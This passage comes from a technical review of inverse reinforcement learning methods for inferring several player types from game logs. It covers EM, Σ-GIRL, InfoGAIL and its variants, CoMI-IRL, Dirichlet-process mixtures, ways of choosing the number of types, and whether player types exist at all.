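| Hours of training | 2.52 | 2.18 | 2.10 |
| Steps solved by the student | 88% | 85% | 77% |
| First test score | 73.9 | 76.2 | 81.9 |
| Learning gain, matching questions | 55.9 | 43.9 | −21.1 |
| Learning gain, whole test | 23.4 | −4.4 | −98.4 |

The sorting did not use the final test scores, so the differences in learning gain are some evidence that the types are real. For comparison, Yang and colleagues fitted a single reward to all the students and grouped them by how closely they followed it. Those groups differed in training time but not significantly in learning gain. Yang and colleagues also report that their types fit the data better than groups from other clustering methods, but they measured fit by likelihood, which is what EM maximises.

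The type called "no learning" is the least reliable. Its 13 members had the highest average score on the first test and so the least room to improve. For such students, a small drop in score produces a large negative learning gain. Someone who drops from 95 points to 85 has a gain of −200%. A few slips by strong students could therefore produce most of the group's very low average, and the large spread within the group (a standard deviation of 340) also suggests this.

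The names of the types also imply more than the method established. Yang and colleagues chose them by comparing test scores and training times, not by examining the fitted reward weights. A student who finishes quickly may value efficiency, but may also find the material easy or have to leave soon.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) continues this work with a method called EM-EDM. It alternates between sorting and refitting in the same way, but handles more than 140 continuous features without first compressing them into a few hundred states. Islam applied it to 53 students who had learned well while choosing between solving a problem alone, studying a worked example and solving it jointly with the tutor. EM-EDM predicted the students' choices better than four methods of learning from demonstrations, including a version of EM-EDM with only one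 type. In one test, Islam fitted the types to students from an earlier semester and predicted the choices of students in a later one. EM-EDM learns a policy for each type rather than reward weights, so it can predict what a student will do next without identifying what that student wants.

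## Methods for large games: gradients, learned type codes, and grouping by behaviour first

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' version of EM stores a value for every state of the game and recomputes all of them whenever the reward weights change. Their puddle grid had 25 states. A level of MiniDungeons has up to 144 positions, 40 possible levels of health and about seven treasures, each of which the hero may or may not have taken. That gives 144 × 40 × 2⁷, or about 740,000, states before counting monsters and potions. If positions and speeds are continuous, a table can't list every state.

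The procedure also needs the transition rule T(s′|s,a). In a modern game, this rule is engine code that a studio can run but cannot easily turn into probabilities, and an outside researcher may have only a log. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, explain why this makes EM difficult. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory under type k is exp(θₖ·f(τ)) / Z(θₖ). Z is the same for all trajectories under one reward, so ranking them doesn't require it, but deciding which of two types produced a trajectory requires the Z of both. Since Z is a sum over all possible trajectories, researchers without a transition rule have to estimate it from sampled play. The estimate is unreliable if the sample misses the trajectories with the highest rewards, which contribute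 most to the sum.

Planning can also take too long. Mone and Oliehoek considered a Bayesian method that would solve the decision problem in every round. With 30,000 recorded moves by simulated robots, they estimated that each round would take about 50 hours, whereas their own method took about two hours in total. They therefore ran a version of the Bayesian method without planning, which almost entirely failed to separate the robots' aims.

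The three main ways around these obstacles are to use the gradient of each player's policy, to train imitators with a hidden type code, and to group the trajectories by behaviour before fitting any reward.

### Rewards from a vanishing gradient

A player whose strategy is already optimal gains nothing from a small change to it. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* to recover rewards from logged play alone.

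Let β be the adjustable numbers that define a player's policy, such as the weights of a small neural network, and let F(β) be the feature counts that the policy collects on average. The policy's expected total reward is θ·F(β). Let G be a table of slopes, with a row for each number in β and a column for each feature, giving the rate at which each feature count changes as that number rises. If the policy is the best one for θ, no small change in β can raise the total, so

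Gθ = 0

Suppose β is a single number that sets how readily the player stops exploring to fight. At the player's present setting, raising β adds three fights for every six discoveries lost, so G = (3, −6) and 3θ₁ − 6θ₂ = 0. If the weights sum to 1, they are (2/3, 1/3), so a fight is worth two discoveries. If fights were worth more than that, the player would already be fighting more.

To estimate G, the researcher first fits a policy to the player's recorded actions, a step known as behavioural cloning. The estimate is then

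Ĝ = the average over trajectories of Σₜ γᵗ gₜ φ(sₜ,aₜ)ᵀ

where gₜ adds up ∇ log π(a|s) over the actions up to time t. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change β to make an action more likely. If treasure tends to follow the actions that a certain number in β encourages, raising that number should bring more treasure. The transition probabilities do not depend on β, so they drop out of the formula. Nobody has to solve the game, or even run it.

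Because the log is finite, Ĝ contains errors, and there may be no θ that makes Ĝθ exactly zero. An earlier method, GIRL, chooses the θ for which Ĝθ is smallest. Ramponi and colleagues call their version Σ-GIRL and minimise

(Ĝθ)ᵀ C(θ)⁻¹ (Ĝθ)

where C(θ) is the covariance of the estimation error in Ĝθ. A slope that the log determines only roughly can therefore be some way from zero without counting much against a reward. As in the World of Warcraft study, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

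This calculation also gives how probable a player's estimated slopes are under each type's reward. EM uses that probability in place of P(τᵢ|θₖ) and alternates between responsibilities and refits as before. The researcher estimates Ĝ only once per player, so each round takes little compute. The researcher still has to choose K and know which player produced each trajectory, though account names in a game log can identify the player.

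Ramponi and colleagues tested Σ-GIRL on a grid with puddles and continuous movement. Some agents walked through the puddles to the goal. Of those that avoided the puddles, one always set off upwards, one always set off downwards, and one chose at random. Σ-GIRL grouped the agents by reward more accurately than the likelihood method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, for which the experimenters had to divide the continuous actions into discrete ones. It also took under two seconds, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for the likelihood method. Grouping also improved the recovered rewards, since Σ-GIRL could recover the right weights for the upward-going agent only when the log included the agent that took the other route.

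They also applied it to 14 real Twitter accounts, using three reward features, which were the popularity of the tweets an account reposted, the number of reposts among the last ten tweets it saw, and the time since its last repost. With K set to 3, one group of four accounts (a bot, a company and two human-resources managers) put 0.78 of its weight on popularity. A group of six put 0.65 on the time since the last repost, which the researchers interpreted as a wish not to repost too often. These readings are plausible but hard to check, because the researchers did not know which tweets each account had seen. They assumed a random 1% of those available, so the record of what each account chose not to repost is partly a guess.

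The gradient can also vanish because a feature doesn't depend on what the player does. That feature's column in G is then zero, so putting all the weight on it satisfies Gθ = 0 for any player. In the World of Warcraft log, moving between zones did not change how long a player had been in a guild, so this method could have put all of every player's weight on relationship. Researchers should therefore drop such features before fitting. The method also works best with small policies. With five reward features, a network with 10,000 parameters has 50,000 slopes, and their full covariance matrix has 2.5 billion entries. For the Twitter accounts, a network with two layers of eight neurons was enough.

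### Codes that behaviour must reveal

Studios that can run their game at high speed can also use generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One neural network, the policy, plays the game. Another, the discriminator, estimates whether each state-action pair came from the policy or from the log of human play. The policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its play as human. The two networks improve together until the discriminator does no better than chance.

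GAIL assumes a single expert, so data from several experts can make it combine their behaviour in odd ways. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) trained GAIL on recordings of people driving in TORCS, a racing simulator. Some drivers overtook on the left and others on the right. The trained car overtook on the right and then swerved left once it was past. Most of its individual moves resembled moves in the recordings, but no person had driven that way.

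InfoGAIL gives the policy a hidden code c, drawn at random before each trajectory, so that one code can come to mean overtaking on the left and another overtaking on the right. The policy could simply ignore the code. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add a recogniser Q(c|τ), which tries to guess the code from the behaviour, and they reward the policy when the recogniser succeeds. The full objective is

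E[log D(s,a)] over the policy's play + E[log(1 − D(s,a))] over the log − λ₁(E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c)) − λ₂H(π)

The discriminator D is trained to raise this quantity, while the policy and the recogniser are trained to lower it. H(c) and H(π) measure the randomness of the code and the policy, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight their terms. The expression in brackets is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and trajectory, which measures how much one reveals about the other. With two equally common codes, H(c) is log 2, or 0.69. If the recogniser always gives the right code probability 1, the bound reaches 0.69. If it always gives each code probability ½, the bound is log ½ + log 2 = 0.

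On 80 overtaking manoeuvres, InfoGAIL's recogniser assigned 81.9% of the recorded moments to the correct side without having seen any labels. K-means reached 55.4%, barely better than chance, and a neural network trained with labels reached 90.8%. InfoGAIL worked from raw images, which would be useful for a game whose internal state is unavailable. But the drivers on both sides wanted to get past the other car, so the experiment shows that the codes captured how people drove and provides no evidence that they can capture differences in what people want.

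InfoGAIL also does not produce reward weights. Once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator D equals one half everywhere, so it cannot be used to rank actions. A studio would get a computer-controlled character that can play in several ways, but not an explanation that designers could apply to a changed game. A related method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), structures the discriminator so that one can extract a reward from it.

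The recogniser causes problems when different types sometimes behave the same way. Fighters and explorers may leave town by the same road, and while they're on it nobody can tell them apart. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that InfoGAIL then penalises even perfect imitation. If m types share an action in some state, the policy loses λ log m of reward for taking it, where λ is the weight on being recognisable. For three types and λ = 1, the loss is about 1.1. This penalty encourages the policy to move unnaturally on the shared road so that its type can be recognised.

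Their alternative, EM-GAIL, compares each type's play with the recorded play assigned to that type, using responsibilities as in EM, so a type is not penalised for actions it shares with other types. They tested both methods on Reacher, a simulated arm that trained programs moved towards different balls. With two possible targets, InfoGAIL sorted 98.3% of moves correctly and EM-GAIL 99.2%. With four, InfoGAIL fell to 52.4%, while EM-GAIL reached 96.8%. EM-GAIL also requires the number of types as an input.

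InfoGAIL also fixes the types' shares in advance. Suppose 90% of players are fighters and the rest are explorers, but the two codes are equally common. If each code stood for one type, half of the policy's play would be exploring, and the discriminator would detect the mismatch with the log. To match the log, the policy has to use the explorers' code for fighting as well, so the codes no longer separate the types cleanly.

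In *Ess-InfoGAIL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues adjust each type's share during training. Drawing a type at random according to the shares is equivalent to adding a Gumbel shock to the logarithm of each share and picking the type with the largest total, as in the economists' model of choice. They replace this maximum with a softmax, so that the draw varies smoothly with the shares and the network can learn them. In a test with four circular paths, two of them much rarer than the others, Ess-InfoGAIL separated all four and InfoGAIL did not.

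Ess-InfoGAIL also uses labels for 0.5% to 2% of the data, and a second hidden number for variations in style within a type. In a log of 10,000 sessions, somebody would have to label 50 to 200, perhaps by watching replays. That is a modest amount of work for some control over what the codes mean. If the labels record what players were trying to do, training pushes the codes towards aims, and the second number can capture differences in style. But labelling a session by its aim is harder than labelling the side on which a car overtook, and any mistakes become part of the types.

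### Sorting first and fitting rewards afterwards

InfoGAIL and its successors learn the types and the imitation policy together, so a mistake in one can spoil the other. Mone and Oliehoek's CoMI-IRL separates the two. It turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, groups similar lists, and then runs ordinary IRL on each group.

The first step uses an encoder, a transformer network like those behind language models. It reads the states and actions in order and produces a summary z. There are no labels to learn from, so the training relies on a trick. The encoder reads each trajectory twice, with some of its connections randomly switched off each time, which yields two slightly different summaries, z and z′. Training then minimises

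−log [exp(sim(z,z′)/ρ) / Σ exp(sim(z,zⱼ)/ρ)], with the sum over the candidate summaries zⱼ in the batch

where sim measures similarity and ρ controls how sharply the formula separates near matches from distant ones. The fraction is a softmax probability of picking out the matching summary from the rest. Further terms pull the summaries of short segments towards the summary of the whole trajectory. The training never indicates that two different trajectories belong together. They end up close only if the encoder finds them hard to tell apart.

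Next, CoMI-IRL builds a graph that links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece is a group. If it doesn't, the Leiden algorithm looks for sets of trajectories with many links among themselves and few to others. CoMI-IRL tries many settings and keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly, so the user doesn't have to specify K. In environments where it helps, CoMI-IRL also strengthens links between trajectories in which actions had similar effects on the robot.

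Mone and Oliehoek compared the method with Ess-InfoGAIL on five simulated robots. Reacher is a two-jointed arm with six possible targets, and Pusher is an arm that moves a cylinder to one of six places. Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah can each move forwards, move backwards or stay balanced. The researchers trained an expert program for each aim and recorded 100 of its trajectories. Ess-InfoGAIL received labels for 1% of the data and was set to find 3, 6 or 12 types. The table gives the agreement with the true groups, averaged over five runs and measured by normalised mutual information, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

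| Robot | True groups | K-means, correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL, K=3 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K=6 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K=12 | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

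Ess-InfoGAIL did worse in every test when K was wrong. On Hopper, its agreement fell from 1.00 with the correct K of 3 to 0.58 with K=6 and 0.42 with K=12. Some drop is inevitable when a program has to return too many groups, but splitting each of the three true groups into equal halves would still score 0.76, the score k-means got with K=6. Ess-InfoGAIL must therefore have mixed trajectories with different aims. The test was harsh, because the researchers simulated too large a K by duplicating labelled examples, so the program had to treat identical examples as different types.

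The encoder helped on Reacher, Walker and HalfCheetah, where different aims produce trajectories that look more alike. It was unnecessary on Pusher and Hopper, where k-means with the correct K clustered perfectly, as did the graph method applied to the original trajectories without specifying K.

The recovered rewards test IRL more directly than the groups do. Mone and Oliehoek measured their distance from the true rewards on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. On Pusher, the distance was 0.34 for the better version of CoMI-IRL and 0.64 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K. CoMI-IRL was also closer on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. But rewards learned from k-means groups were statistically about as close as CoMI-IRL's in all four tasks, even with K set to 12. Much of the gain in these tasks seems to come from separating grouping from reward learning, and less from grouping well.

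CoMI-IRL can also take in new behaviour without starting again, which would suit a game that gains new kinds of players after an update. In tests that held back some of the aims and added them later, it found the new groups correctly on Reacher and Pusher, but ended up with four or five groups on the robots with three aims.

The reported running times for Reacher are about 30 minutes for CoMI-IRL and 41 minutes for Ess-InfoGAIL with six types, but the CoMI-IRL figure includes reward learning for only one group. Learning the rewards for all the groups one after another on a single machine would bring its total to about three hours.

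All these trajectories came from trained programs, in equal-sized groups, with one policy for each aim. Human players with the same aim differ in habits and ability, and some types may be very rare. Mone and Oliehoek expect their graph method to struggle with very unequal groups and call for a study with real users.

### One motive or two ways of moving?

In Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups, although the researchers had built in only six aims. A two-jointed arm can usually reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, and the method split every target into an elbow-up and an elbow-down group. It scored 0.84, which is the score that splitting each of six equal groups exactly in half would produce, so it probably made few other mistakes.

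Mone and Oliehoek consider the finer division an advantage, and for imitation it is. Their program can reach any target with the elbow up or down on request, while Ess-InfoGAIL mostly learned one posture per target. For inferring rewards, the split is an error, because the true reward depends only on the distance to the target. The reward learned for each of the twelve groups also penalised the other posture. The average distance of these rewards from the true reward was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six types. When the researchers combined the two rewards for each target by taking the larger, the distance fell to 0.54, but they could do this only because they knew which groups shared a target.

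Grouping by reward avoids this kind of split, as the puddle experiment showed. Some agents set off upwards and others downwards, but one reward explained both, so Σ-GIRL could combine their data. In a game, the method could put explorers who ride and explorers who walk in one group, as long as riding is not one of the reward features.

Behaviour-based grouping can also wrongly merge players whose motives differ but whose play looks alike. Suppose two players take the same 99 steps and then reach a fork, where a fighter enters the caves with probability 95% and an explorer with probability 5%. In EM, the shared steps cancel if they are equally probable under both rewards, so entering the caves favours the fighter type by 19 to 1. An encoder that summarises the whole trajectory may place the two players close together because 99% of their steps are the same. Any IRL method applied to that group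 would return a pooled reward. If the players never reach a fork, grouping by reward cannot separate them either.

Grouping by reward is a good choice only if the model has suitable features from the start. If it has no feature for discovery, EM sorts explorers by whatever else they do, and later rounds may not correct the mistake. Grouping by behaviour lets a researcher inspect the groups before committing to any reward. However, an encoder may pick up differences between levels or recording faults as readily as differences between players. Simpler clustering did this in *Rogue Trooper* and *MicroRTS*.

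A split is easier to repair than a merger. The researcher can fit one reward to two suspect groups together and check whether it predicts new play from each about as well as their separate rewards do. If it does, the groups probably share a motive. To undo a merger, the researcher has to re-sort the group's members, without knowing which groups need it. When motives matter more than imitation, it therefore makes sense to start with rather too many behavioural groups, combine those that one reward can explain, and then re-sort the players with EM. Snoswell and colleagues' warm start partly works this way, since it uses behavioural clusters only as a first guess.

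## Choosing the number of types

Researchers have to set the number of types before running EM, and they cannot choose it by fit to the log alone. A model with K + 1 types can match any model with K types by using one reward twice, so its best likelihood is never lower.

### Testing on new players, or charging for each type

The most direct check on K is to fit the model to some of the players and test it on the others. For each K, the researcher runs EM on, for example, four fifths of the players and computes the log-likelihood of the rest. A type that only fits noise in the first group won't improve the fit to the second, so the held-out likelihood levels off or falls once K is too large. Repeating this with each fifth held out in turn gives an average and a standard error for every K. The curve is often nearly flat around its peak, so researchers commonly choose the smallest K whose average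 is within one standard error of the best.

The split should keep all of a player's sessions together. If a player's Monday session is used for fitting and the Tuesday session for testing, a type fitted to that one player's habits will predict Tuesday well, and K will come out too high. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Trying K from 1 to 8 with five splits takes 40 runs of EM before any restarts, and each run requires planning through the game many times.

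The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) needs only one fit for each K. It selects the K with the highest value of

log L − (p/2) log n

where L is the likelihood of the log, p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. With five features, another type adds five reward weights and one population share, so p rises by 6. With 1,000 players, the new type must therefore raise the log-likelihood by at least 3 × log 1,000, or about 21 units.

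In the quest example, each reward has two weights, so BIC penalizes a second type by about 10 units of log-likelihood. When each of 1,000 players chooses three times, two types raise the log-likelihood by about 840 units over one, and BIC selects two. When each player chooses only once, the pooled reward already fits the data exactly, so a second type cannot improve the fit, and BIC selects one type although there are two. The right K for a log can therefore be smaller than the number of types in the population.

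Long logs create the opposite problem. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 players differ slightly from everybody else. Giving them their own type splits the population into shares of 98% and 2%, and the split alone lowers the log-likelihood by about 98 units. With the penalty of 21, the new reward has to raise the log-likelihood by about 119 units to justify the extra type, or about six for each of the 20 players. If each player made 200 choices, the new reward only has to make each choice 3% more probable on average, a difference that may mean nothing to a designer.

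It is also unclear whether n should count players or choices. With 200 choices each, 1,000 players make 200,000 choices, and counting choices instead of players raises the penalty for adding a type from 21 to 37 units. Neither figure is quite right, because BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation in which the penalty for a parameter grows with the amount of data that bear on it. A type's population share depends on the 1,000 players, so its penalty is about 3.5 units. The type's five weights depend on all its members' choices, so for a type with a fifth of the players, their combined penalty is about 26.5 units, for a total of about 30. If counting players and counting choices lead to different values of K, the evidence for the extra type is weak, and the held-out test is worth running.

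### The Chinese restaurant process

A Dirichlet-process mixture does without a fixed K. It allows any number of types and uses a prior that favours few. The usual description of this prior is the Chinese restaurant process, in which each arriving customer either joins an occupied table, with a preference for crowded ones, or starts a new table. If nₖ of the first n − 1 players belong to type k, the n-th player

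- joins type k with probability nₖ / (n − 1 + α);
- starts a new type with probability α / (n − 1 + α).

The concentration α controls how readily new types appear. With α = 1, the second player starts a new type half the time and the hundredth player 1% of the time. Adding up these probabilities over all players gives the expected number of types, which is about five for 100 players and about ten for 10,000.

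These probabilities do not yet take the players' behavior into account. Suppose the first 99 players are 60 fighters and 39 explorers. The hundredth then has a prior probability of 60% of being a fighter, 39% of being an explorer and 1% of being a new type. If this player's log is 500 times as probable under a newly drawn reward as under either existing one, the probability of a new type rises to 500/599, or about 83%.

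*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) combines this prior with IRL. The program goes through the trajectories one at a time and uses the restaurant process to propose a type for each, drawing a random reward if the type is new. It always accepts a proposal that makes the trajectory more probable, and otherwise accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. It then adjusts each type's reward slightly to better explain its members, adding some random noise. After many rounds, the groupings and rewards it has passed through form a sample from the posterior distribution, which gives the researcher a range of plausible answers.

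One test used a simulated highway with three driving styles and three trajectories per style. Averaged over ten data sets, the program found between 3.1 and 3.3 types, depending on the prior for rewards, and lost about 0.36 units of value compared with driving by the true rewards. EM with the correct K of 3 used only 2.2 types and lost 4.53 units, while EM with K = 6 used 3.1 types and lost 0.89. Much of the program's advantage therefore came from avoiding local optima, which spare types also help EM avoid. Fitting a separate reward to each trajectory lost 0.52 units, less than either version of EM.

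Choi and Kim also used a version of Mario Bros, with three trajectories from each of four players. One was an expert who collected coins and killed enemies, one preferred collecting coins, one preferred killing enemies, and one ran to the end of the level, avoiding both coins and enemies. The program found five types. The last two columns show what an agent did per level when it acted on each type's reward.

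| Type | Trajectories | Weight on kills | Weight on coins | Kills | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 expert, 1 coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
| 2 | 2 coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 2 enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 1 enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 3 runner | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

Choi and Kim count one mistake, the coin collector's trajectory in type 1. The program also split the enemy killer's trajectories between two types, although both types reward killing and penalize coins. EM did worse even after 100 restarts. With K = 8, for instance, it grouped two of the enemy killer's trajectories with the runner's. Twelve trajectories are very few, but the recovered weights do resemble descriptions of the players.

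### Faster and deeper versions

*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) builds the restaurant process into EM. The program computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each existing type or to a new one, then draws one type from those probabilities. This removes types that have very little probability. The program also improves each reward by one small step per round instead of refitting it completely. In a small grid with three rewards, it needed an average of 7 rounds to find the right number of types, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's program.

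Rajasekaran and colleagues simulated 25 trajectories of aggressive drivers, who cut in front of other cars, and 25 of evasive drivers, who kept away from them. On a simple grid, the program started with many types and reduced them to two in under 20 rounds. EM with K = 2 often put every trajectory in one group. They used α = 3 and got similar results for values up to 10. For 50 trajectories, the expected number of types under the prior is about 9 when α = 3 and 18 when α = 10, so the data easily outweighed the prior.

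In a more realistic driving simulator, again with 25 trajectories of each style, the program found five types, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 trajectories. The two large groups matched the two styles. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the other ten trajectories to inconsistencies in the controller that drove the cars, and consider it useful that the program set them aside. This would also be useful in a game if the leftover trajectories came from crashes or idle players, but a group of four might instead be a rare type, and its size alone is not enough to tell.

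Both programs assume that a reward is a weighted sum of given features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with a neural network. All types share the lower layers, which turn raw descriptions of a state into features. Each type has its own final layer, which turns those features into a reward, so adding a type requires only a new final layer.

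One of their tests used a grid of 1,024 cells in two colours, where a cell's reward depended on how many neighbouring cells had a certain colour. They varied the number of true rewards from one to six, with 16 trajectories for each, and compared the adaptive program with versions fixed at K = 2 and K = 5. The fixed versions did worse when K was too low or too high, while the adaptive program was less sensitive to the true number. In the tests with simulated robots, an imitation method with a preset K also did worse when K was wrong.

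In this test, which had three true rewards, α values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values gave too few types, and higher values gave too many. The results may have been sensitive to α because each trajectory had only eight steps, which gives the prior more influence than a longer trajectory would. A Dirichlet process replaces the choice of K with the choice of α, so the result should be checked at several values of α, especially when trajectories are short.

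Researchers disagree about which approach is more practical computationally. Snoswell and colleagues prefer EM because they consider it easier to compute. Choi and Kim's program converged much faster than EM in their grid experiment, but they used a version of EM that solved a complete IRL problem for every type in every round. EM with shortened refits would have been a stronger baseline.

### More data can mean more types

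A Dirichlet-process mixture can fail to find the true number of types, no matter how many players it is fitted to. Miller and Harrison (2013) prove this in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*. They draw numbers from a single bell curve and fit a mixture of bell curves of exactly the right width, with α = 1. As the data grow, the posterior probability that there is only one type, the correct number, goes to zero.

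This happens because the restaurant process gives small groups substantial prior probability. With α = 1, the prior probability that n players all share one type is 1/n. The probability that exactly one player has a separate type while the rest share one is 1/(n − 1), which is slightly higher because any of the n players could be the one alone. The data do not reliably correct this. Most players fit the common type better, but a few behave so oddly by chance that a separate type fits them much better, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations averages 1. Splitting off two players adds about half as much prior probability as splitting off one, splitting off three adds about a third as much, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.

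In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, also from 2013, Miller and Harrison extend the result to many other models, but prove only that the probability of the true number stays below 1. For discrete data, this weaker result holds if some outcome is possible under every component. Softmax players in a finite game meet this condition because they take every available action with positive probability.

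The extra clusters usually do little practical harm. In a simulation with four true components, Miller and Harrison saw four large clusters and a few tiny ones. They attribute the problem to misuse of Dirichlet-process mixtures rather than a defect in them, since these models estimate the overall distribution very well. A studio can usually ignore a "type" with three players out of 10,000, but it shouldn't report the number of clusters as the number of kinds of player.

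Miller and Harrison recommend a prior on K itself, which leads to the true number when the model is right. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that if the researcher instead puts a prior on α and estimates it, α shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and the number of clusters can converge to the truth. Their proof for several types requires that the types never produce the same data. Softmax players violate this requirement because a fighter always has a small probability of playing exactly like an explorer.

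The problem is more serious when the model of each type is wrong. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that when the components have the wrong form, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow, even with a prior on K. The fit keeps adding types to compensate for the mismatch. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) warns that the estimated number can then depend strongly on the amount of data. No real player follows the softmax rule exactly with five features, so this applies to every game log.

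### Are there types at all?

Even a perfect method for choosing K would return an answer when there are no types to find. Psychologists have argued about this problem for two decades in work on growth mixture models, which group people by how a measured characteristic changes over time. According to *Mixture class recovery*, Bauer and Curran found in 2003 that when data did not follow a bell curve, several classes could look best even if the population was a single group.

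The same can happen with rewards. Suppose players' weights on combat are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the logs are long enough to estimate each player's weight with a standard error of 0.2. A mixture in which all players of one type have the same weight can only approximate this spread with one weight per type. With 1,000 players, BIC would select roughly seven types. If the logs for the same players were four times as long, the standard error would halve, and BIC would select roughly fourteen.

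Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) distinguish this use of classes, as points that approximate a smooth distribution, from the common interpretation of them as real subpopulations. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* warns that researchers often use the same fit statistics for both purposes, and so extract too many classes and attach meaning to them. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that in many cases there are probably no distinct groups.

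Muthén, in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, answered Bauer and Curran with new statistical tests and with checks against outside facts. His example of an outside check is whether pupils whose mathematics develops poorly between grades 7 and 10 later drop out of high school. The learning gains in the tutoring study served as a similar check. Such checks can show that the differences between players matter, but they can show that players fall into types only if the types predict the outcome better than a continuous score does.

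Games researchers have a similar dispute over whether to describe players with labels or scores. Tondello, Arrambide and colleagues (2019) argue in *I Don't Fit into a Single Type* that players have several overlapping motives of different strengths, so scores on several traits, like Yee's motivations, describe them better than a single label, like one of Bartle's four kinds of player. They wrote 50 statements, such as "I like completing games 100%", and collected answers from 332 people. After a factor analysis, they kept 25 statements that measure five traits: aesthetic, narrative, goal, social and challenge orientation. People's scores were correlated with their stated preferences for game elements and playing styles.

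Tondello and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of BrainHex, a questionnaire that assigns players to seven types. More than 50,000 people had filled it in, but the analysis could distinguish only three types from their answers. This is good evidence against those seven types, but weaker evidence against types in general. Factor analysis assumes continuous traits, so finding five of them does not test whether players cluster at certain combinations of scores. Another group that Tondello and colleagues discuss measured players' interest in five kinds of game activity and clustered the scores into seven types.

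In IRL, reward weights can describe both types and traits. The weights work like trait scores, since one player can put weight on both combat and exploration, and a type is a point in the space of weights. Whether players cluster around a few such points or spread out between them is an open question.

### Letting every player differ

If players spread out, one can model the spread directly. Each player i has weights θᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the probability of that player's log is

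P(τᵢ) = ∫ P(τᵢ|θ) N(θ|μ,Σ) dθ

Economists call this a mixed logit with normally distributed coefficients. With five features it has 20 parameters, five for the means and 15 for the covariances, compared with 17 for three types and 23 for four. The covariances can also represent patterns that types capture only roughly, such as a tendency for players who like combat a little more to like exploring a little less. But the integral has no simple formula, and approximating it with 200 sampled sets of weights requires 200 rounds of planning, compared with four for four types.

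In the same model, each player's reward is a shared reward plus an individual deviation. Suppose the weight on combat has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 across players, and the estimate from one player's log alone is 4, with an error variance of 1. The best estimate for that player is halfway between, at 3. With a log four times as long, the error variance falls to 0.25 and the best estimate rises to 3.6. Estimates for new players therefore start near the average and move toward the values from their own logs as they play.

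*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward and its own level of consistency, both drawn from population distributions that the method learns from all the demonstrations together. The simplest algorithm samples many possible populations, samples a reward for each demonstrator from each population, and gives the most weight to the samples that make the recorded actions probable. In a second version, the researcher specifies how close to optimal the demonstrators probably are, instead of assuming a softmax policy.

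The approach was tested on randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per reward. With 20 different rewards, it lost less value than an otherwise similar method that assumed one shared reward. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, because it learned the population better while the shared-reward method slowly got worse. The test favoured the approach, because the simulated rewards came from the kind of population it assumes. Choi and Kim object that the approach does not try to group trajectories with similar rewards. This matters if the population consists of fighters and explorers with nobody in between, because a single normal distribution would put many players in the empty middle.

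### Types, traits or a rough division

Both kinds of model assign a probability to a new player's log, so the held-out test can compare them. If a normal distribution of weights predicts new players as well as the best mixture does, there is little reason to believe in types. A researcher can also simulate players from the fitted normal distribution and run the whole procedure for choosing K on them. If it finds five types among simulated players who have none, finding five among the real players is weak evidence for types. The analysis can also be repeated on shorter logs. The estimated number of well-separated types should level off once the logs are long enough, whereas with a continuous spread of weights it keeps growing as the logs get longer.

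Assigning players to types with high confidence is poor evidence that distinct types exist, since a long log pushes responsibilities towards 0 or 1 even if tastes vary smoothly. Better evidence comes from estimating each player's weights separately, where the logs are long enough, and looking for gaps that are wide compared with the errors. If there are gaps but players also vary within each group, one can give each type its own normal distribution. This usually needs fewer types, since small variations no longer require extra ones.

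Often the studio doesn't need to know whether the population has natural boundaries. If it can afford to build only three versions of a quest, it needs a useful division into three either way. In the cola study, too, the number of types mattered less than the price responses it produced.

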